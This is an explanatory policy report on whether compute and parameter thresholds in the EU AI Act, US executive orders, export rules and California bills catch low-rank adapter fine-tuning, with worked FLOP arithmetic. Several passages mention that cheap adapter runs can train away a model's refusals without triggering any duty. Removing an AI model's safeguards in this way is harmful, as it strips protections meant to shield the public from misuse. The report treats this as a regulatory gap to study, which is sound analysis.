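# Whether compute and parameter thresholds in AI rules hold against low-rank adapter fine-tuning

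## How training compute, parameters and low-rank adapters are counted

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or policy places special duties on an AI model's developer, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set one at 10^26. Some rules instead use the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model and change during training. As of January 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds specific to AI were based mainly on training compute.

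Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and this stage has traditionally taken nearly all of the compute. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, which is called the base model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters, also called weights, for download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes a family of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that Meta released in this way.

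Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular and inexpensive fine-tuning method that keeps the downloaded weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It raises the question of whether someone can use an adapter to make a model below a threshold more capable while keeping it below the threshold. It also raises the question of whether someone who changes a model above the threshold, for instance by training away its refusals, takes on any duty for the change. Experiments can test how much an adapter can teach a model, and the wording of the rule determines who owes a duty, but both questions also depend on how much a fine-tuning run adds to the compute and parameter counts.

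### Why regulators count operations

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the plan for the run, before the model exists, but nobody can calculate its capability that way. Scaling laws connect the two. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls along a power law as parameters, data and compute grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss as 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Increasing either N or D lowers the loss but requires more compute.

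In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds on the grounds that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They concede that each correlation is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk, but good enough for a first filter that picks out models for closer testing. They also argue that the measure is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same architecture and algorithm gets a weaker model. That argument seems right for someone who trains from scratch, but it is much less clear that it covers someone who starts from a downloaded model, which already has the capability that another developer's compute produced.

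### Six operations per parameter per token

For each token it reads, a model multiplies nearly every parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter, so a forward pass (the computation of an output) costs about 2N per token. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how each parameter should change, and it costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues add the two to get 6N per token, and over a whole training run:

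training compute ≈ 6ND

The rule is accurate enough for this purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimate. The rule mainly leaves out the computation that compares tokens with one another (attention), which grows with the length of text the model processes at once. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this adds about 8% for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that processes 8,192 tokens at a time (arithmetic). An error of that size matters only for a model very close to a threshold. D counts tokens processed, so a text used three times in training counts three times.

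Two base models, with sizes taken from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, put numbers on this:

- Base A has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. 6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP (arithmetic).
- Base B has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Here the arithmetic agrees with the figure that the Llama Team report for their largest model.

Base A is therefore under both the European and American thresholds, with about 3.7×10^24 FLOP to spare under the European one. Base B is over the European threshold but under the American one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. Base A thus took about twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and Base B falls between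 GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Base A and Base B fall on opposite sides of the European line, and Base B took six times the compute, but the real models behind them had fairly similar test scores. The Llama Team reported that the 405-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The scores were 73.8 and 68.0 on the mathematics test MATH, and 51.1 and 46.7 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This fits the general pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the exponents in scaling laws are often so small that large multiples of compute reduce loss only modestly. The smaller model's scores also depended partly on the larger model's compute, because the team used its largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. An adapter that raised Base A's score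 by four to six points on a test like these would have closed the gap with Base B on that test, though not necessarily on anything else.

Two models with the same number of parameters can also take very different amounts of compute to train, and a rule that counts only parameters misses the difference. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters like Base A, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 5.9×10^23 FLOP (arithmetic), less than a tenth of the compute used for Base A. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, whereas Base A was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain small models on purpose because they cost less to run after training.

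Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N in the formula is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3×10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Base A's, although it has nearly six times as many parameters.

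### What a low-rank adapter is

A language model consists mostly of large weight matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and train two thin matrices beside it, A with r rows and d_in columns, and B with d_out rows and r columns. The adapted matrix is

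W' = W + (α/r)BA

The number r is the rank of the adapter, and whoever trains it picks the value. The constant α sets how strongly the correction counts. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like its base. From then on only A and B change. The bet behind the design is that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, and so fits into a matrix of low rank. (How well adapters learn in practice, and where they fall behind full fine-tuning, is a question for experiments.)

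*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters per matrix as r(d_in + d_out), where r is the adapter's rank, compared with d_in × d_out for the matrix itself. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has a width of 8,192. A rank-16 adapter on a square matrix of that width has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, which is 0.39% of the matrix's about 67 million.

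The same calculation for every attention and feed-forward matrix (including the non-square ones) in that model's 80 layers gives about 207 million trained parameters, or 0.3% of 70 billion (arithmetic from the dimensions the Llama Team publish). At two bytes per parameter, the adapter file is roughly 400 megabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the base model's weights.

While the adapter is a separate file, someone could argue that the model has grown from 70 billion parameters to 70.2 billion. Usually even that small increase is avoidable. BA has the same shape as W, so a modifier can add the two once and store the sum in place of W. Hu and colleagues designed adapters this way so that the adapted model would run as fast as the original. The merged model still has 70 billion parameters, with different values, so it falls on the same side of any parameter threshold as the original,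 whatever it learned from fine-tuning.

### What it costs to train one

Training a low-rank adapter with 0.3% as many parameters as the full model takes about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, derives this fraction using one square matrix and one token. In this calculation, N is the width of the matrix, not the number of parameters in the whole model, and the unit is the multiply-add, which is two FLOP.

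Full fine-tuning does three things with the matrix:

- The forward pass multiplies the input by W, at a cost of N² multiply-adds.
- The backward pass multiplies the error signal by W on its way to the earlier layers, for another N².
- The backward pass also computes how each entry of W should change, for another N².

Training every entry of an N × N weight matrix W takes 3N² multiply-adds per token: N² to pass the input forward through W, N² to pass the error signal back through it, and N² to calculate how its entries should change. An adapter leaves W frozen, which removes the last N². The input still has to pass through W for the model to produce any output, and the error signal still has to pass back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The adapter's own two matrices have N × R parameters each, where R is the rank, and the full forward and backward computation on both takes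 6NR. The total with an adapter is therefore 2N² + 6NR.

Dividing by 3N² gives a ratio of 2/3 + 2R/N. For a width of 8,192, this works out to 67.1% at rank 16 and 72.9% at rank 256. The ratio reaches 100% at a rank of N/6, or about 1,365 for this width, and above that an adapter takes more operations than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512, so practical adapters are well below that point. The two-thirds figure has since become common guidance. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a how-to guide in the documentation for its training software, gives it as about 67% and includes scripts that set the rank in one line.

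For a whole model with N parameters, full fine-tuning on D tokens takes three multiply-adds per parameter per token, or 6ND floating-point operations in total. A low-rank adapter takes slightly more than two, or about 4ND. Like the 6ND rule, this count leaves out attention, as Thinking Machines Lab acknowledge, and the omission could be significant for long texts. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the answers it trains on, which takes about 2N operations per token. This brings an adapter run to roughly 6N for each token it both generates and trains on (arithmetic).

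Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, at 32.5 tokens per second per chip with full fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA. LoRA therefore cut the time per token by a quarter, less than the third expected from the operation count. Training time also depends on moving data around, which probably explains most of the difference.

Adapters save more memory than compute. A common training method stores a gradient and two running averages for every trained parameter, and an adapter has few trained parameters. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" reports a cut in the memory needed for GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. This saving lets people with modest hardware fine-tune large models, but a count of training compute does not include it.

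Someone filling in a compliance form could easily underestimate the compute used to train an adapter by counting only the trained parameters. *UberWeb* defines N in the standard formula, 6ND, as the number of "(trainable)" parameters. This works for pre-training, where all parameters are trainable, but not for adapters. With 207 million trained parameters and 10 million tokens, 6ND would give 1.2×10^16 FLOP. The real figure is about 225 times higher, because the 70 billion frozen parameters are still used in every forward and backward pass.

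### Ten million tokens on Base A

Suppose someone downloads Base A and trains a rank-16 adapter on 10 million tokens, enough for several thousand worked examples of a thousand tokens or more. The modification compute, which counts only the operations in this run, is 4 × 70×10^9 × 10×10^6 = 2.8×10^18 FLOP. The table compares this figure with the alternatives. All entries are calculated rather than measured.

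| Run | Formula | FLOP | Parts per million of the base's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Base A | 6ND | 6.3×10^24 | 1,000,000 |
| Full fine-tuning of Base A, 10 million tokens | 6ND | 4.2×10^18 | 0.67 |
| Adapter on Base A, 10 million tokens | 4ND | 2.8×10^18 | 0.44 |
| The same adapter run, wrongly counted by trained parameters | 6ND, with N = 207 million | 1.2×10^16 | 0.002 |
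| Adapter on Base B, 10 million tokens | 4ND | 1.6×10^19 | 0.43 |

The adapter run adds less than a millionth to the compute that went into Base A. The share is nearly the same for Base B because the number of parameters cancels out, leaving two-thirds of the ratio of adapter-run tokens to pre-training tokens. A modifier's share is therefore tiny for a model of any size, as long as the fine-tuning data is tiny next to the pre-training data.

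An Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, the figure Heim and Koessler use. At that rate, the adapter run would take one chip two and a half hours, and pre-training Base A would take it about 640 years (arithmetic). Real training reaches less than half of peak speed, and the weights of Base A would have to be spread over several chips, so the adapter run is more like an afternoon on a rented server, which a student could still afford.

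A rule could count cumulative compute, which is the sum of the two amounts. For Base A with its adapter, that is 6.3000028×10^24 FLOP. To push Base A past 10^25 FLOP, a modifier would have to train adapters on about 13 trillion tokens, nearly as many as in its pre-training and equivalent to repeating the 10-million-token run 1.3 million times.

Rules could also set a separate, lower limit for fine-tuning. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including one by Scher and colleagues that would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. That limit is far stricter than any figure for whole models in current law, but the 10-million-token adapter run is still some 36,000 times below it. On Base A, an adapter run would reach the limit at around 360 billion tokens. A limit low enough to cover the 10-million-token run would also cover a vast amount of harmless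 fine-tuning.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding the rest. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they know of, apart from one small robotics model that used twice its pre-training compute. Many downstream developers also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so measuring and reporting every version would be a heavy burden. The EU's rules differ on what counts. Heim and Koessler are clearly right on the arithmetic, because including fine-tuning makes no practical difference for an adapter.

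The same paper cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If Base A gained even the low end of that range, it would be as capable as a model trained with 3.2×10^25 FLOP, about three times the European figure, while its counted compute would barely change. The estimates cover many techniques besides fine-tuning, and they don't show that a 10-million-token adapter could do as much. But they do show why a small number of added operations is poor evidence that capability has changed only slightly.

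*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference compute, lists fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model as one of four ways to reach frontier capability below a training-compute threshold, citing Pistillo and Villalobos. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that no regime has an independent technical means of checking whether someone has used fine-tuning to get around a threshold. It is hard to see how such a check could work for a run of 2.8×10^18 FLOP, except by testing the finished model.

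Base B poses a different problem. It exceeded the European threshold before anyone downloaded it, and it stays above the threshold whatever a modifier does. Suppose the modifier's 10 million tokens train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The run adds 1.6×10^19 FLOP to 3.8×10^25, and 10 million tokens of cooking recipes would add the same amount. The compute count can establish that Base B is subject to duties. Whether any of those duties pass to the modifier depends on how a given law defines a developer or provider, and on whether it sets a test for modifications.

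## Executive Order 14110 and United States federal policy after it

Executive Order 14110 put its reporting duties on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or meant to. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, it directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from them. Those reports had to cover a company's training plans, who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives three figures that matter here:

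- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, above which a company had to report a model.
- 10^23 operations for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.
- "At least tens of billions of parameters", one condition in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

The definition was also limited to models that apply across a wide range of contexts and that perform well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order gives the examples of helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control.

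Base A and Base B both have enough parameters to meet the definition, with or without an adapter. An 8-billion-parameter model is presumably too small, however capable an adapter makes it. The definition refers to the parameters a model "contains", so all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model like Trinity Large would count, not just the active ones.

Developers didn't have to report a model just because it met the definition. The order required Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and until Commerce did so, the two compute figures determined which models had to be reported.

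### Where 10^26 came from

The order does not show how the 10^26 figure was derived. The figure was provisional, and Commerce was to replace it and regularly update the replacement in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other officials.

The best public evidence about the choice of threshold is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and said this "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's tracking of large models. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

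This fits the estimates for individual models. Epoch's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released seven months before the order, is about a fifth of 10^26, and Base B's compute is 38% of 10^26. Judging from where the number falls, the government seems to have picked a round number that was above the compute of every existing model and that the next generation would exceed. Neither document links 10^26 to any specific dangerous ability, or explains why the threshold should be five times GPT-4's compute instead of twice or twenty times. By Epoch's estimate, even GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have stayed under the threshold.

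The biological figure is a thousand times lower, and the order doesn't explain that choice either. It may be lower because specialized biological models are usually much smaller than language models.

### Two ways to count an adapter

The order's reporting duty covered "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. It left open whether "trained" included fine-tuning, and whether a second company's training compute should be added to the first's. If compute is cumulative, an adapted model's total includes all the compute ever used to train it; otherwise, a company that modifies a model counts only the compute used for the modification.

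The table shows the results of applying both to the 10-million-token adapter. Its last row is for a hypothetical open-weight model with a trillion active parameters and 1.2×10^26 FLOP of pre-training. All figures are calculated.

| Base model | Cumulative compute with the adapter | Modification compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 6.3×10^24, under | 2.8×10^18, under |
| Base B | 3.8×10^25, under | 1.6×10^19, under |
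| Hypothetical model over the line | 1.2×10^26, over | 4×10^19, under |

The ambiguity makes no difference for Base A and Base B. On the cumulative reading, a modifier would need to train adapters on about 335 trillion tokens, 22 times Base A's pre-training data, to bring Base A up to 10^26 operations. If only the modifier's run counts, the requirement rises only to 357 trillion tokens.

The two readings give different results when the base model already exceeds the threshold. In that case, the cumulative reading requires every company that fine-tunes the model to report as a developer, whatever its purpose, while the other reading exempts them all, including a company that trains the model to stop refusing requests.

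The biological threshold is much lower, at 10^23 operations. Suppose the 10 million fine-tuning tokens are protein sequences. The fine-tuning run then uses mainly biological data but falls far short of the threshold. Counting pre-training as well puts Base A far above it, but nearly all of the model's 15 trillion training tokens are still ordinary text. The clause would therefore cover this adapter only if a regulator counted the data from fine-tuning alone but the compute from both stages.

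The Bureau's proposed rule settled part of this. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included fine-tuning. It also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, which is the convention behind the 6ND and 4ND formulas. But the trigger was "any AI model training run using more than" 10^26 operations, and the rule had no provision for adding one run to another. On its most natural reading, then, an adapter run is a training run of 2.8×10^18 operations, and the modifier owes no report, even for a base over the line. (The missing provision might also have let an original developer split one large job into several smaller runs.)

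The order required companies to report models, whereas the proposed rule also covered individual citizens, permanent residents and anyone else located in the United States. That would have included a student with a rented server, but the student would have needed about 36 million times as much compute to reach the reporting threshold.

Commerce collected some information under the order through a mandatory survey, sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developers. It never finalized the proposed rule.

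### Safeguards and the definition

The definition of a dual-use foundation model covered a model even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse. A developer therefore couldn't argue that a model was no longer dual-use because it had been trained to refuse questions about weapons. This was sensible, because trying to train refusals away takes little compute.

It also meant that removing the safeguards did not change a model's classification. If Base B could give serious help with a cyberattack, it was a dual-use foundation model even while it refused to do so, and it remained one after someone trained the refusals out. The order attached no duty to removing the safeguards.

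The words "could be easily modified" also make other people's fine-tuning relevant to the status of the base model, so a developer had reason to think about what an adapter could bring out. Training an adapter in an afternoon on a rented server is presumably among the easiest modifications, although the order didn't define "easily". Under this wording, whoever modifies the model is only a possibility that the original developer should take into account.

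Section 4.6 of the order names the removal of safeguards as a security risk of publishing model weights, and it called for a Commerce Department report within 270 days on the risks and benefits of models with published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce agency, released *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report assessed the risks that open weights add to those already posed by closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, which left people who modify models with no new duty.

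### The dispute over compute

While Commerce was working on its rule, researchers were debating whether compute should trigger duties. Heim and Koessler favor compute as a first filter, largely because a developer knows the figure before training. Capability tests require a trained model, and by then the developer may already have created something dangerous or had it stolen. Cloud providers can also verify the compute figure to some degree, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves small companies alone. They would use later tests to choose safeguards.

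In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon single out the wrong models. Small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and prompting methods all improve performance while adding little or nothing to the compute counted. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, since scaling laws forecast loss much better than performance on particular tasks. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also criticized the Bureau's reliance on compute thresholds. A similar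 argument arose in California, whose governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with its own compute threshold, in September 2024.

Heim and Koessler can accept much of Hooker's evidence, because they already call compute a crude proxy. Whether a crude proxy that is available early is worth having seems to depend on which mistake it makes. Testers can clear a harmless model that it flags, with some delay and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the test that would have exposed the mistake. Missing an adapter that made Base A dangerous would be a mistake of the second kind, and here Hooker's criticism seems right. The criticism is much weaker against the case for watching a company that is about to spend a very large sum on a new model.

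Hooker recommends thresholds that move as models change and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk, but these remedies would help less with adapters than her diagnosis might suggest. A moving threshold would still be unlikely to catch a run of 2.8×10^18 FLOP. An index that included capability scores could do better, but only if someone tested the adapted copy.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), AI policy writer Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that a model's training compute has become a worse guide as developers get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning and from computation at the time of use, and that some of the risk lies in what a company does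 before it releases anything. A spending test could miss a small company with a dangerous model. It would certainly miss someone who only fine-tunes an existing model, since they might spend no more than the rent on a server for a few hours. Ball and Ramakrishnan may accept this limitation because they are concerned with the conduct of frontier developers, but their proposal does not close the gap in coverage for adapter fine-tuning.

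### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that addressed fine-tuning much more explicitly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the control on weights began at 10^26 training operations, including any later training such as fine-tuning. The export rule therefore counted compute cumulatively, which the order had left open.

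The control did not cover published weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a further exclusion for any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as developers released larger open models. The control did not apply to Base A or Base B, with or without an adapter, because both are published and were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

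If the most advanced published model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, a literal reading would have controlled a private adapted copy of it unless another exception applied. The copy's weights would be unpublished, and its cumulative compute would be a tiny fraction higher than the original's. The control would have applied even though anyone could download the original.

The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, has two more provisions on modified models. One, on foreign-made weights, specifies that controlled items include those "further trained or modified" by fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or other techniques. A controlled model therefore remained controlled after someone added an adapter. However, the duty concerned where the weights went, and the rule placed no extra duty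 on a modifier who removed safeguards.

The other provision applied to data-center operators that the Bureau had approved to receive advanced chips. They needed permission to train a controlled model outside a list of close American allies, but they could fine-tune one there without it if the fine-tuning used no more than 25% of the original training operations. (A later proposal would set a line at 15%.) For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5×10^25, or two-thirds of the total used to train Base B. This limit could stop a company from doing a large part of a model's training abroad and calling it fine-tuning, but an ordinary adapter run would have used less than a millionth of the allowance.

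President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The export rule remained in place, but in May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Testing for cyber capability

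The next federal attempt to single out frontier models used cyber capabilities rather than a compute figure. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order specifies that none of this is a mandatory license or preclearance. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, describing the target as models with a "meaningful step-change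 in cyber capabilities", as opposed to incremental new versions.

The order also required a framework to put the arrangement into practice, and officials took companies through it at the White House on August 4. The framework's text was not public, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to release it. Outsiders know its terms from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Several of them told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, disclaims any restriction on open models after release, and does not clearly define "state of the art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes the thresholds as unknown to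 the public and to much of the industry.

If a 10-million-token adapter made Base A much better at hacking, a good capability benchmark could reveal it, while the older compute and parameter counts would look the same as before. But someone has to submit the model for testing. The program is voluntary and, on these accounts, leaves out open models, so it doesn't cover a person who adapts Base A and posts the result online. A company that fine-tunes an open model and sells access without publishing the new weights has a closed product, which might qualify if it were capable enough. Because the threshold is classified, the company would have to ask the government whether its product qualifies.

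Removing safeguards doesn't create a duty under Order 14409 either. The order does direct the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That includes people who use a modified model, but prosecution depends on the crime, regardless of who trained or altered the model.

The exclusion of open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering including open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials had considered restricting such models, while Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

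Much of the pressure comes from Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose developers have little reason to volunteer for American tests. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures the administration has weighed, including trade restrictions and an official advisory against using the models. In 2025 the administration also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. This duty would have applied to companies that hosted a model, even if they had not trained it. Someone who fine-tuned the same model and ran it on their own machine would apparently have had no such duty.

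## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature has tried two approaches to fine-tuning. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, left the original developer responsible for most modified copies of its model. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, adds the compute from fine-tuning to a model's total, but places its duties on people who use huge amounts of compute themselves. Someone who trains an adapter on a rented server would not count as a developer under either bill.

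Both texts start at 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110, so Base A and Base B fall outside them with or without an adapter. Testing them requires an example with more training compute. Base C is the earlier hypothetical open-weight model with a trillion active parameters, but trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. Training the 10-million-token adapter on it again takes 4×10^19 FLOP.

### SB 1047 and the "covered model derivative"

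The text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave two ways for a model to become a "covered model":

- original training with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million
- fine-tuning of an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million

Anyone who did either became the developer and took on all the bill's duties. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the two compute figures, but not the dollar figures.

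Training the adapter on Base C takes 1/750,000 of the 3×10^25 operations needed for it to count as a new covered model. A modifier would have to train adapters on 7.5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The run also costs far too little to qualify. It costs about $40 at $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which the bill's compute and cost thresholds for original training coincide.

Under SB 1047, smaller fine-tuning runs were supposed to produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer stayed responsible. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarizes the bill as making the fine-tuner responsible for large runs costing $10 million or more, and the original developer responsible for the rest. The bill's wording doesn't quite produce that result, because it defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning stayed within 3×10^25 operations and cost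 *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, the definitions work out as follows:

| Fine-tuning run on a covered model | Costs $10 million or less | Costs more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^25 operations | No status | Derivative; the original developer answers for it |
| Above 3×10^25 operations | No status | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer |

Nearly every adapter belongs in the top left cell, which looks like a drafting mistake. In June 2024 both definitions had only the compute figure. The legislature added the $10 million floor in August, apparently without noticing that the definition of a derivative needed a ceiling instead. A court might well have followed the law's evident purpose.

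Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have had to consider adapters, because it had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications" of the covered model, a term that expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

Until June 2024, the bill stopped treating a fine-tuned copy as a derivative once the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original training compute. The EU later chose a proportion too, of one-third. Because a downloader may not know how much compute went into the base model, the developer also had to supply enough information to apply the test. thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that developers had to disclose the number of training operations "so we can divide by four". For Base C, the 25% threshold would have been 5×10^25, somewhat higher than the fixed figure that replaced it. Training an adapter would not reach either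 threshold.

### What the original developer owed

Before training Base C, its developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, including a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similarly serious harms. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards against it or its derivatives causing such harm. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

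Some duties applied only to copies under the developer's control. The developer had to be able to shut those copies down, and it had to protect them from unsafe modification and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. The ban on release and the duty to take reasonable care over derivatives were not limited to those copies.

A developer also couldn't use its license to shift the liability to users, because the bill voided contract terms that did so in exchange for access. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute. For Base C, the maximum would be $20 million at the price used above.

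The bill placed no duties on the person who modified the model. Someone who spent $40 training Base C to answer questions about weapons would not have been a developer under it.

In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this division of responsibility could work. The original developer had to guarantee the safety of its model against any fine-tuning below 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that made a model covered. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

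Its example was GPT-4, which was trained on 13 trillion tokens according to a leaked and perhaps unreliable specification. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million used in training. A change in behavior can be as harmless as a new tone of voice, so the example doesn't establish how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model dangerous. It does suggest that a limit of 3×10^25 had little relation to that amount.

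The committee tried to fix this by letting a new state body adjust the thresholds as evidence came in. The August amendments weakened that fix, because a fine-tuning run costing less than $10 million would never have made the modifier a developer, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

### The open-weight objection

Companies that publish weights objected to being held responsible for changes they couldn't prevent. Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter to Wiener, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, asked the legislature to limit duties to situations the developer controls and warned that open-sourcing would otherwise become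 unviable.

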